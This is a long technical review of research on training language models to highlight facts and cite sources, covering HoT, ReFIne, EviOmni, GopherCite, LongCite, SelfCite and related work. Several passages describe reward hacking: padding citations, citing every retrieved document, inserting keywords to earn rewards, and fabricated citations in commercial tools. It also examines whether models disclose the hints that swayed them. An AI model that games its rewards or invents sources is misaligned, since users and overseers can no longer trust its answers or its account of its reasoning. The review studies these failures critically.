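Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the tags go. In the demonstrations, they left the question tags in place but moved the answer tags to random phrases. When four models answered new questions after seeing these demonstrations, accuracy was 2.13 points lower than with normal HoT but still 1.21 points higher than with CoT.

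The scrambled demonstrations still repeated the question, and repetition alone added 1.7 points in the ablation. Repetition could therefore explain all of the gain that remained after scrambling, with the tags in the answers contributing nothing, so the result does not show that tag placement hardly matters.

The loss also varied by dataset. Accuracy fell by 9.93 points on AQUA, but by 0.50 on each of two other datasets and 0.80 on a third. If the overall figure is a simple average over the paper's six named datasets, the average drop on the five other than AQUA is about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the scrambled demonstrations made models less likely to write tags on AQUA, in which case the drop there came from missing tags rather than misplaced ones.

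The researchers scrambled the tags the models read, not the tags the models wrote. They think the models often still tagged the new questions properly, so the test can't show what happens when a model's own highlights are wrong.

It does show that a model can beat CoT when given demonstrations in which the links between answer and question are meaningless. So a developer who sees accuracy rise after adding highlights can't conclude that the highlights mark the facts the model used.

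### Fine-tuning two small models

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on responses written by Gemini-1.5-Pro. Gemini wrote 3,187 HoT responses to questions from 17 datasets and, separately, 3,187 CoT responses. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each small model on the HoT responses and another on the CoT responses, then compared both copies with the original model on five tasks from outside the 17 datasets.

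One of the test puzzles places "a pair of permanently infertile lions" in a field. Each fertile mature pair produces another pair every month, and the question is how many pairs there are after 13 months. The Qwen model trained on CoT treated the lions as fertile, doubled their number every month and answered 8,192. The one trained on HoT repeated the question with tags, noted that the lions would never reproduce and answered 1.

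The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two maths columns contain competition problems with an added condition.

| Model | Trick puzzles | AIME maths | MATH500 maths | Causal judgement | Time arithmetic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 13.8 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 39.5 | 18.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen, CoT training | 28.8 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, HoT training | 38.8 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
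| Llama, original | 11.2 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 30.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama, CoT training | 13.8 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 29.5 | 45.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama, HoT training | 18.8 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 32.0 | 52.5 | 25.0 |

HoT training beat CoT training on all five tasks for both models. HoT prompting did not beat CoT prompting as consistently, even with much larger models. The paper gives the HoT-trained Llama's mean score as 27.02, but its five task scores average 25.01. Its lead over the CoT-trained version is therefore 5.8 points, not 7.8.

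Some of the test sets are very small, judging by the scores. Apart from rounding, every score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 80 on the puzzles, 34 on AIME and 50 on MATH500. If those are the sizes, Llama improved from one correct answer to four on AIME, and its lead over CoT training on the puzzles was 15 correct answers to 11. The scores on the other two tasks fit sets of 200. Over all 564 questions, both HoT-trained models got about 34% right. Qwen got 15% after CoT training and 25% before any training, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its higher score with HoT. Llama got 29% after CoT training, so chance is harder to rule out.

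Qwen's result has a different problem. CoT training made the model worse, and its score on causal judgement fell from 39.5% to 15.0%. An older version of this task allows only yes or no answers, so a score this low suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. HoT training left Qwen's score on the task almost unchanged, with 80 correct answers instead of 79, yet the task accounts for almost a third of HoT's 16-point lead over CoT. HoT's 11.6-point lead over the original model is probably a fairer measure of what Qwen gained.

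The most important gap is that the researchers didn't train a copy on repeated questions without tags. A model that has just written "permanently infertile lions" may be more likely to take the infertility into account, with or without tags around the phrase. Repetition alone raised accuracy in the prompting tests, so it could well explain part of the gain here, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

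Gemini wrote the two training sets separately, so they also differ in more than format. Gemini-1.5-Pro was 1.7 points more accurate on those 17 datasets with HoT prompts than with CoT prompts, so the HoT-trained models may have learned from slightly better answers. The test tasks are not entirely new to the models, because the 17 training datasets include an easier causal judgement task and a set of questions about dates.

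### What attention entropy measures

Nguyen and colleagues explain the gains by saying that HoT-trained models pay more attention to the tagged facts. Their evidence is attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention weights over the tokens it has read:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. For example, if the words "infertile", "lions", "a" and "field" are one token each and each gets a weight of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 (using natural logarithms), the highest possible value for four tokens. If "infertile" gets 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94. If one word gets all the attention, the entropy is zero.

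On the trick puzzles, HoT training reduced the entropy from 2.150 to 1.773 for Qwen and from 1.671 to 1.524 for Llama. CoT training left Qwen's entropy almost unchanged at 2.141 and raised Llama's to 1.847. Qwen's reduction under HoT training is like going from an even spread of probability over 8.6 tokens to one over 5.9.

So HoT-trained models concentrate their attention more, but entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the attention. In the example, the entropy is 0.94 whether the weight of 0.7 goes to "infertile" or to "a".

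Another measurement in the paper makes the "tagged facts" explanation less likely, at least in its simple form. In the final layer of two large Llama models prompted with HoT, the tags received 4.53% of the attention on average. The words inside the tags received 2.32%, less than the 2.80% that the same kind of words received under CoT. The researchers suggest that the tag tokens may carry information about the words they enclose. That's possible, but the fine-tuned models' low entropy might simply reflect attention to the tags, which CoT responses don't contain.

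Attention is only a proxy for influence. A more direct test would have been to delete "permanently infertile", run the model again to see whether it starts counting cubs, and then check whether HoT training makes that change more likely.

### Tagged sections in reasoning models

Nguyen and colleagues proposed fine-tuning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, to highlight facts in their reasoning, but they didn't carry this out. Their prompted example with DeepSeek-R1 shows why it might be worth doing. The model worked through the problem without any tags, and only then repeated the question and tagged it, so the tags can't have guided that reasoning.

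In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to respond in six tagged sections, always in the same order: the model's understanding of the problem, the facts it will rely on, a plan, the main reasoning, the final answer, and a self-assessment with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The facts section is not strictly a highlight, because the model lists the facts in its own words, but it is the same kind of claim about what the answer is based on.

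To make training examples, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write the sections one at a time for 10,000 maths problems. They threw out the examples with wrong answers, which left about 8,000. This skewed the remaining confidence scores upwards, so the researchers adjusted them to include more low scores. They then fine-tuned three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting examples.

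After that came RL on 2,000 problems, 1,400 of which Qwen3-8B had previously got wrong. The method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same problem (four in this case) and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score was:

R = ¼ (r_correct + r_structure + r_reference + r_confidence)

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The structure term is 1 if every tag appears exactly once and in order. The confidence term is 1 − (p − c)², where p is the stated confidence divided by 10 and c is the correctness term, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the confidence score out. The reference term gives a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the main reasoning, which is meant to make that reasoning draw on the earlier sections.

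That last check is very easy to pass: "My understanding of the facts is poor, so I plan to guess" would earn full marks on it. It also has a large effect on the total score. A well-formed response with a right answer, a confidence of 8 and all three words scores 0.99, but only 0.74 without the three words. A wrong answer with the three words and a confidence of 2 also scores 0.74.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a "Plain" version of each model on the same amount of data. These models learned from ordinary reasoning followed by an answer, and their RL rewarded only correctness. The baseline is well matched, but it differs from ReFIne in both format and reward, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused a result.

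The training directly rewarded some of the measured behaviors. More than 99.7% of responses had the right structure, and nearly all stated a confidence level. Depending on the model, the section and the test set, between 7% and 66% of responses named a given section in their reasoning after SFT, and between 82% and almost 100% did so after RL. These figures show that the training worked as intended, but they provide little evidence about whether the sections are faithful.

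### Did ReFIne make models more open about hints?

Hints make a better test because the reward didn't cover them. Sun and colleagues asked each question twice, the second time with a sentence attributing the correct answer to an authoritative professor. They then counted how often the response mentioned the hint in cases where a model was wrong without it and right with it.

ReFIne models scored higher than Plain models on all four test sets at all three sizes. The table shows each model's average score over the test sets, including the original Qwen3 models.

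| Model size | Original Qwen3 | Plain | ReFIne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The gains for the two larger models are substantial. The smallest ReFIne model mentioned hints more often than its Plain counterpart, but slightly less often than the original model. At that size, plain training seems to have reduced disclosure, and ReFIne mostly avoided the loss. Sun and colleagues warn that the original models are not a fair baseline, since they had far more training data. That matters most for accuracy. The model's own starting point seems like the obvious comparison for judging whether training made it more or less open.

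The researchers attribute the effect partly to the facts section, which encourages a model to list everything it has been told before solving the problem. This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the result shows. A model that lists every statement in the prompt will mention the hint even if the hint didn't affect its answer, whereas a faithful explanation would mention the hint only if it did.

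Across all problems, including those where the hint changed nothing, ReFIne models were 1.28 times as likely as Plain models to mention the hint. Where the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, the ratio of the average scores was 1.27. These similar ratios look more like the result of thorough listing than of a better account of what mattered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the hint also raised ReFIne's accuracy 1.35 times as much as Plain's, so there may have been more cases in which a mention was appropriate.

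A thorough list of facts still helps a person check the answer. If the professor's opinion is on the list, the reader at least knows that the model had it. But if the list always includes everything, the reader can't use it to tell which items to worry about.

ReFIne produced a similar result on a different kind of model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen3. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.95 on AIME problems and from 0.66 to 0.91 on school maths, but barely changed on graduate-level science questions (0.86 to 0.87).

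The scores also vary considerably between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained the smallest model three more times with identical settings, and its hint scores on one maths set were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the Plain model. The paper reports a single training run for the two larger sizes, where the gains are biggest.

### What RL added

Sun and colleagues also had another model, QwQ-32B, judge whether the main reasoning kept to the sections before it by following the stated understanding, using only the listed facts and carrying out the plan step by step. Between 90% and 100% of responses passed each check with RL, compared with between 89% and 100% without it.

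RL made no visible difference to how consistently the models were judged to follow their understanding, facts and plan. They already did so nearly all the time after SFT alone, although most of them seldom mentioned those sections by name. RL then taught them to mention the sections, which the reward encouraged.

Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, judged that between 92% and 98% of the added references appeared next to reasoning that drew on the section they named. This is decent evidence against the crudest kind of reward hacking, in which a model inserts the three words at random. It also fits the view that the models were already using the sections and just learned to say so.

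The high consistency scores seem fairly sound. Claude Opus gave even higher scores than QwQ-32B, and people recruited online gave somewhat lower ones, between 0.83 and 0.94. But all of these judges compared parts of the text with each other, and a model could settle on its answer before writing anything and still produce six consistent sections.

The paper doesn't report how often the models mentioned hints after SFT but before RL, so the improvement could come from the format, the reward or both. In an ablation on the smallest model, the researchers removed the reference term from the reward, and the average hint score fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, well within the variation between identical runs. The reward for naming sections therefore probably isn't what made the models mention hints.

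The format reduced accuracy. On three harder sets of competition problems, the ReFIne models scored below the Plain models in all nine comparisons, with the biggest gap (56.7% against 68.3%) for the largest model on AIME 2025. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite with HoT. The most likely reason is the difference in starting models. Their tiny models were ignoring facts in the question, so almost anything that directed them back to it would help, whereas the Qwen3 models already reasoned at length and had less to gain from restating the problem.

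### Right structure, wrong content

If a model doesn't use a tagged section to reach its answer, changing the section's contents should not change the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this on problems that the ReFIne models had answered correctly. They multiplied every number in the understanding, facts and plan sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, left the tags and the original problem unchanged, and had the model continue from there.

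The fall in accuracy depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Model size | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | MATH-500 | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.3 |
| 4 billion | 36.8 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 billion | 18.8 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 9.5 |

The sections clearly influence the answers to some extent, as when the miscopied number of immigrants led Llama-3.1-70B to a wrong answer. But the largest model still got about nine in ten of the school maths problems right when every number in its list of facts was corrupted. According to the researchers, larger models often began with the wrong numbers, then went back to the original problem and corrected the mismatch.

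It is good for a model to answer correctly even when its facts section is wrong, but this makes the section a weaker explanation, because the answer evidently doesn't have to come from it. On these figures, better models' answers depended less on the facts they had written down.

Even the drops in the table probably overstate the effect of corruption, because some answers would have changed anyway. The test used only problems that the model had already solved, so the starting accuracy was 100% by selection, and the paper doesn't report accuracy when a model continues from uncorrupted sections. This matters most when a model is often wrong. The smallest model averaged 25% on the multiple-choice science questions, so many of its right answers there may have been lucky guesses. It would presumably have lost a lot of them on a second attempt even without corruption, and the biggest drop in the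 table is for this model on these questions.

The researchers also tested the self-assessment by replacing random words and numbers in the reasoning with arbitrary tokens, keeping the final answer, and having the model state its confidence again. Average confidence fell on every test set, which they took as a sign that the models do assess their reasoning. The smallest model's confidence on AIME problems fell from 6.7 to 5.2 out of 10, which supports this reading, but the largest model's confidence on school maths fell only from 9.80 to 9.67. A careful reader who found arbitrary tokens in a derivation would surely lose more confidence than that, so the largest model's score seems to depend mainly on something else, perhaps the final answer or how easy the problem looks.

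In both tests the researchers corrupted the text after training. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on well-formed tags with the wrong content, such as HoT responses with the tags moved to random phrases. If a model trained that way were as accurate as one trained on correct tags, the gain would have to come from the format. If it were much less accurate, that would show that tag placement matters for learning, which the scrambled demonstrations could not establish.

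### Rewarding evidence that is enough to answer

The reference term in ReFIne rewards a model for naming its facts section. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward that checks whether the facts are useful. It was built for systems that search a collection of documents and put the best matches in the model's prompt. Most of the retrieved text is usually irrelevant, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained a model to pick out the part that answers the question.

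The model, EviOmni, writes three tagged parts: reasoning about the passages, the extracted evidence and an answer. During training it answers each question three times, once seeing everything, once seeing everything except the extracted evidence, and once seeing only the question and the extracted evidence. The answer reward is the average word overlap between these answers and the reference answer. The model also gets smaller rewards for short evidence and correct tags. Training uses GRPO.

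Answering from the evidence alone is a version of the sufficiency half of the removal test. Zhao and colleagues delete the hidden text from the input and process the rest from the beginning. If they only blocked the model's attention to the hidden text, information from it could still affect the answer, because the model's internal representation of the evidence would already include some of that information.

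The first experiment was a small SFT run on about 620 examples from DeepSeek-R1. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to reason before extracting text, and another learned to extract it straight away. The extracted text contained the reference answer 75.2% of the time with reasoning and 70.8% without. On a dataset that neither copy had trained on, the figures were 67.7% and 60.6%. So it helps to let a model reason before it marks its evidence, at least when the aim is to find the right passage.

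After RL on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, EviOmni's extracts were 38 times shorter than the full passages and almost as useful. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave exactly the reference answer to 42.0% of test questions with the full passages, 41.1% with only the extracts, and 13.7% with neither. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from more than one passage, the model did slightly better with the extracts than with the full passages (20.5% against 19.2%), presumably because the extracts left out distracting material.

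To isolate the effect of the sufficiency reward, Zhao and colleagues trained versions with only one of the three answer rewards each and averaged the results over three datasets. The version with the sufficiency reward, which is based on answers from the evidence alone, scored 39.1%. The version rewarded for answers from the full context scored 38.6%, and all three rewards together gave 39.5%. Rewarding evidence that suffices on its own is practical and doesn't hurt accuracy, but the improvement at this scale is small.

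EviOmni's evidence also may not faithfully explain the model's answer, because the reward compares each answer with the reference answer, not with what the model would have said after reading everything. If a misleading passage would have caused the model to answer wrongly, the reward favours evidence for the right answer over that passage. This is sensible for a search tool, but an explanation should show that the passage misled the model.

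The other reason is the familiar problem that a selector may work out the answer first. EviOmni writes its own short text as evidence, so it can reach a conclusion from the passages and then present that conclusion as evidence. At a compression of 38 times, 500 words of passages become about 13, enough for little more than a sentence containing the answer. Such a sentence would easily pass the sufficiency test, even if it left out the facts that led the model to the answer. Making the model copy its evidence word for word from the passages would partly prevent this, since a reader could at least find the sentence in its original context.

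## Models trained to cite their sources

Much like a highlight, a citation links a statement in an answer to a span of the model's input, so that a reader can check one against the other. Of the trained methods similar to highlighting, citation is the most developed. Researchers have trained models to cite since at least 2022, and one project used 44,600 examples, 14 times as many as the HoT fine-tuning experiment.

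A highlight in the widget problem marks a phrase in the question, where most of the text matters. A citation usually points to a sentence or passage in a document where most of the text is irrelevant, so much of the skill is in finding the evidence. HoT tags the question before answering, whereas most citing models write a statement first and then cite a source for it. A citing model can therefore write something it remembers from training and then find a sentence that matches it.

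### Learning to quote from human preferences

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. The system fetches web pages through Google Search, and the model writes a claim, the title of a page and a quote from it. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quote is a sentence from an article about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*. While the model is quoting, the software can restrict it to exact text from the page, which prevents errors like Llama's change of 231 immigrants to 201.

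The researchers first prompted Gopher with a few demonstrations, had people rate its answers and fine-tuned it on the good ones. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 33,242 of these comparisons to train a smaller "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. They then used RL to train GopherCite to score well with the reward model, which could also select the best of several answers when the system was in use.

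An answer counted as good if raters found it both "plausible" and "supported". Plausible means only that the answer is a reasonable reply to the question. Supported means the quote is enough to convince the rater the whole answer is true. The table gives the share of good answers to 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| System | Good answers (%) |
|---|---|
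| Prompted, model writes the quote | 20.7 |
| Prompted, text matching finds the quote | 42.1 |
| SFT, one answer | 36.4 |
| RL, one answer | 46.3 |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 57.9 |
| RL, best of 16 answers | 66.9 |

When the model wrote its own quote and gave one answer, training raised the success rate from 20.7% to 46.3%. However, prompting Gopher for an answer and then searching for the most similar passage scored only four points lower, which is within the margin of error. The big improvement came from generating many answers and using the reward model to choose one. No prompted system in the comparison used this method, so it's hard to say how much of the final lead required training Gopher itself.

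On short factual questions, the best version reached 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence chosen by people. But GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A quote from a page about a fictional world can fully support a false claim. The reward model also receives only the quote, as a user would, so it can't penalise a quote that the next sentence on the page contradicts.

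Menick and colleagues say explicitly that their method doesn't try to make the quote a faithful account of why the model made the claim. Their format has the probability:

P(answer, quote | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quote | answer, question, pages)

The model chooses the quote after writing the answer, and training rewards quotes that people find convincing. The quote may still come from the passage the model used for its answer, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

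### Learning from machine-made citations

GopherCite needed paid raters for each round of training. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used existing models to make the training data instead. GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote and answered a question about a long document. A search tool then used each sentence of the answer to find related chunks of the document. GLM-4 attached the chunks to the statements they supported and narrowed each chunk down to particular sentences. The researchers discarded answers in which fewer than 20% of statements had citations, and fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the rest.

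Their main measure, citation F1, is the harmonic mean of two scores from GPT-4o. Recall measures how fully the cited text supports each statement, and precision measures how many of the cited snippets are relevant. For example, a recall of 60 and a precision of 80 give an F1 of about 69.

With one demonstration in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 19.7 and GPT-4o averaged 65.6. LongCite-8B, trained from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 72.0. Its citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o. The small prompted models often broke the citation format or found no evidence, much as small models struggled with HoT prompts.

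Asking for citations in a prompt also tended to make answers worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4. To see whether training a model to cite had the same effect, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. That copy scored 67.6 for correctness, and LongCite-8B scored 71.7.

This comparison is better controlled than any in the HoT fine-tuning experiment, because the two copies learned from the same answers. It suggests that learning to mark evidence can itself improve a model's answers. The effect may be smaller than it looks, since a later team reran LongCite-8B and measured 69.6, which halves the gain. Zhang and colleagues compared some answers by hand and found that the citing model drew on the whole document, while a model trained without citations relied more on the beginning.

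The training citations are limited as explanations. The pipeline wrote each answer first and then searched for text that supported it, so the citations identify sentences that support the answer without showing which ones GLM-4 used to write it, let alone which ones a different model would use.

### SelfCite's reward

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, took LongCite-8B and trained it further with a reward based on the model's own probabilities. The reward uses both halves of the removal test. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the full document and E the cited sentences:

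drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward = drop + hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the statement has a log-probability of −10 with the full document, −18 with the cited sentences removed and −11 with only the cited sentences. The drop is −10 − (−18) = 8, so removing the cited sentences makes the statement about 3,000 times less likely. The hold is −11 − (−10) = −1, so keeping only the cited sentences makes it about 2.7 times less likely. The reward is 8 − 1 = 7.

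The full-document term cancels in the sum, so −11 − (−18) gives the same 7. The cancellation does no harm when choosing between citations for one statement, because the full-document probability is the same for all of them.

Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes its answer as usual, then samples ten possible citations for each statement. Many of the ten are duplicates, which leaves about five to choose from. The system keeps the one with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged.

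Best-of-N is slow because the model has to score every candidate, so the researchers also trained the model to choose good citations the first time. They took 2,000 documents and questions from the LongCite data, ignored the original answers and had the model write its own. Each training pair contained the same answer twice, with the best-of-N citations in the preferred version and the model's first citations in the other. They used SimPO, a form of preference optimisation that doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

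| Model | Citation F1 | Mean citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, run again | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With best-of-N | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With both | 79.1 | 94.7 |

Using both adds 5.3 points, and preference training barely changed the correctness of the answers (69.8 against 69.6). For comparison, Anthropic's newly launched commercial citation service, built on a much larger model, scored 81.3.

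### Citing more instead of citing better

SelfCite's reward, like other removal rewards, favours longer citations. The researchers excluded candidate citations of more than 384 tokens unless they came from a single sentence. For preference training, they also evened out the lengths of the preferred and rejected citations, mostly by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected one.

On HotpotQA, preference training with the length adjustment raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Without the adjustment, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew to 153 tokens, because the model had learned to cite more text. Even with the adjustment, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lengthened citations to 195 tokens and lowered F1 to 64.4.

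Longer citations also account for some of the best-of-N gain. With a stricter limit of 256 tokens, citations were almost as short as the original model's, and F1 on HotpotQA was 66.4, compared with 68.8 under the usual limit. So about half of the improvement remains when length barely changes.

Search agents can also take the shortcut of citing every document they retrieve. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and uses a judge model to penalise irrelevant citations.

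### How closely the reward tracks what the model used

SelfCite's training signal comes much closer to measuring faithfulness than GopherCite's or LongCite's. A sentence gets a high reward only if it changes the probability of what the model wrote, and no person or outside model decides what counts as good evidence. Chuang and colleagues say they are aiming for contributive attribution, in which citations identify the text that caused a statement and not merely text that agrees with it.

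But the reward only ranks candidate citations, so a statement can receive a citation even if it didn't depend on the document. Suppose the model knows a fact from training, and the statement has a log-probability of −3.1 given only the cited sentence and −3.2 given the rest of the document. The reward is 0.1, compared with 7 in the earlier example. If the other candidates score zero, best-of-N still selects this citation, and the reader sees the same kind of reference for both statements. Developers could also use the reward to hide or mark citations that score below some threshold.

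Repeated facts cause a different problem, as "dreadful" and "pathetic" did in the film review. If a document states a fact twice, citing both sentences earns a much higher reward than citing one. Citing both is reasonable if the citations are meant to show what the model depended on, but it gives the reader more to check.

Training could also change what the model depends on, which would make rewards from the earlier model out of date. Chuang and colleagues ran three rounds of training, generating new pairs for each round. F1 kept rising, but most of the gain came in the first round.

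The main results use citation F1, so they show that GPT-4o found the citations better supported, but not how much more the model relied on the cited text. One experiment suggests that support and reliance are closely related on these tasks. The researchers labelled about 11,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ContextCite. This method removes random sets of sentences up to 256 times and estimates how much each sentence affects the probability of the answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these labels and then applied SelfCite.

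The model scored an F1 of 71.5, compared with 73.8 for LongCite-8B, even though its training showed only which sentences affected its output, not which ones supported its claims. In ordinary question answering over documents, the sentences a model uses and the sentences that support its answer must often be the same. The cases where they differ matter for faithfulness, and an average F1 doesn't separate these from the rest.

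### Smaller spans

A LongCite citation covers at least a whole sentence, while a HoT highlight may be only a few words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models to mark spans shorter than a sentence. In one of their examples, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981", but it goes on to discuss bleaching and pollution and refers only to "the reef". Their annotation rules therefore require marking the opening phrase of that sentence and the earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef.

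They fine-tuned two small models using LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap with human-marked spans rose from 0.46 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.40 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the training set. One passage describes 500 human-made examples plus 1,000 machine-made ones, but another reports the same 0.73 for the 500 human-made examples alone. Either way, a model can apparently learn to mark short spans from 1,500 or fewer examples.

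These models receive a question and a finished answer, and mark the text that supports the answer. The answer could have come from a person or another model, so readers can use the marks to check it but not to learn how it was produced.

Another example shows how the two purposes can conflict. A passage about the Indian state of Assam says in two sentences that Dispur is the capital. A method that deletes one sentence at a time finds that neither matters. LongCite marks both. Chen and colleagues' model marks one, which they prefer because a reader needs only one. SelfCite's reward would probably favour marking both, which seems the better choice for explaining the model's behaviour.

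Shorter spans can also make citations worse. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared citations of different sizes in four models while keeping the total amount of cited text the same. Citation quality was lowest for single sentences and highest for paragraphs. Moving from single sentences to the best-performing size improved citation quality by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. In one example, the name "Alberic III" and the relationship that answers the question are in different sentences, so neither sentence supports the answer alone. "The reef" presents the same problem, and Chen and colleagues' rule of adding the clause with the name is one way around it. The problem may come more from cutting text into fixed pieces than from marking too little of it.

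### Checking and correcting each citation

*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a draft with citations, check each citation and then write a corrected answer. Despite the method's name, its citations point to whole passages, but its checks are fine-grained. The model labels each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage doesn't support the statement) or irrelevant (the passage supports the statement but is unrelated to the question).

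Two small outside models supply these labels for training. The main model first learns from full examples of drafting, checking and correcting through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards accurate labels, good citations and answers, and corrections that are at least as good as the draft. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's citation F1 rose from 77.4 in the draft to 84.7 in the correction, and the share of reference answers it included rose from 38.6% to 43.1%. A prompted GPT-4 from 2023 had a citation F1 of 71.9.

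Models can learn to repair their own citations, but the repair may make the citations less faithful. If a model bases a statement on an irrelevant passage, a faithful citation would name that passage, but FineRef trains the model to replace it. The answer improves if the model also rewrites the statement using better evidence. But citation F1 rises even if the model keeps the statement and only finds a more respectable source, in which case the reader loses a useful warning that the statement was based on an irrelevant passage.

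*RSAT* (2026) trained small models to cite cells in a table as they reason. When the researchers removed the reward for grounding the reasoning in the cited cells, the grounding score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for a Qwen model and from 0.972 to 0.031 for a Llama model. The outputs were still well formatted and cited real cells, but the paper describes the citations as "essentially *random*". One would expect this from a model that could earn its reward through format and brevity alone.

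*REFACT* (2026) is closer to HoT because its models cite facts from a long text as they reason. Rewarding models for citing facts that matched the source had mixed effects across tasks. Average results were best when training also rewarded them for citing enough facts to answer the question, a sufficiency check like EviOmni's.

Rewarding citations doesn't always improve the rest of an answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained an agent to write research reports, then continued training one copy with a citation reward and another without. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks and the other averaged 61.2, so the citation reward didn't improve overall quality in that set-up.

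### Finding the right words without training

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested how well untrained models can cite both a document and an exact quote. Their framework, FullCite, includes three methods. The first only prompts the model. The second restricts the model's next token so that every quote is exact, as GopherCite does. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact quote with the most similar passage in the cited document.

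The table compares average scores for prompting and replacement across three sets of questions. Evidence F1 measures how much the quote overlaps with the correct one, and similarity measures how close the quote is in meaning to the model's claim.

| Model and method | Evidence F1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompting | 8.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, replacement | 38.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompting | 19.1 | 67.4 |
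| Gemma-3-12B, replacement | 30.9 | 71.5 |

Yeginbergen and colleagues report a trade-off in which better evidence comes with lower similarity between claim and citation. Qwen showed this trade-off, with similarity falling on all three sets of questions, but on average Gemma did not. The trade-off therefore looks like a feature of one model rather than of citation in general.

Even for Qwen, the lower similarity may not be a loss. The researchers point out that a model writing a claim and a quote together will tend to make them similar, whether or not the quote supports the claim. A prompted model can reword its claim and present that as a quote, which would score well on similarity despite being poor evidence.

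The study also found that 81.8% of citations on one set of biomedical questions pointed to the first two of five documents. The models may have mostly used those two, in which case the citations are accurate but the models made too little use of the other three. Or they may have read all five and cited whichever came first. Deleting documents one at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

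### Audits of citing systems

Citations in products are less accurate than the best benchmark scores might suggest. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2025) audited public search and research tools, including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, with a language model as the judge, after checking the model's agreement with human raters. In the tools' "deep research" modes, which search at length before writing a report, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Many statements had no support in the sources the tools listed.

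Access to the right documents doesn't eliminate fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Magesh and colleagues that put the fabrication rate at 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may be part of the cause, because it rewards answers that look supported. GopherCite's raters could see the quote, but a rater who sees only a case name has little reason to mark down an invented one.

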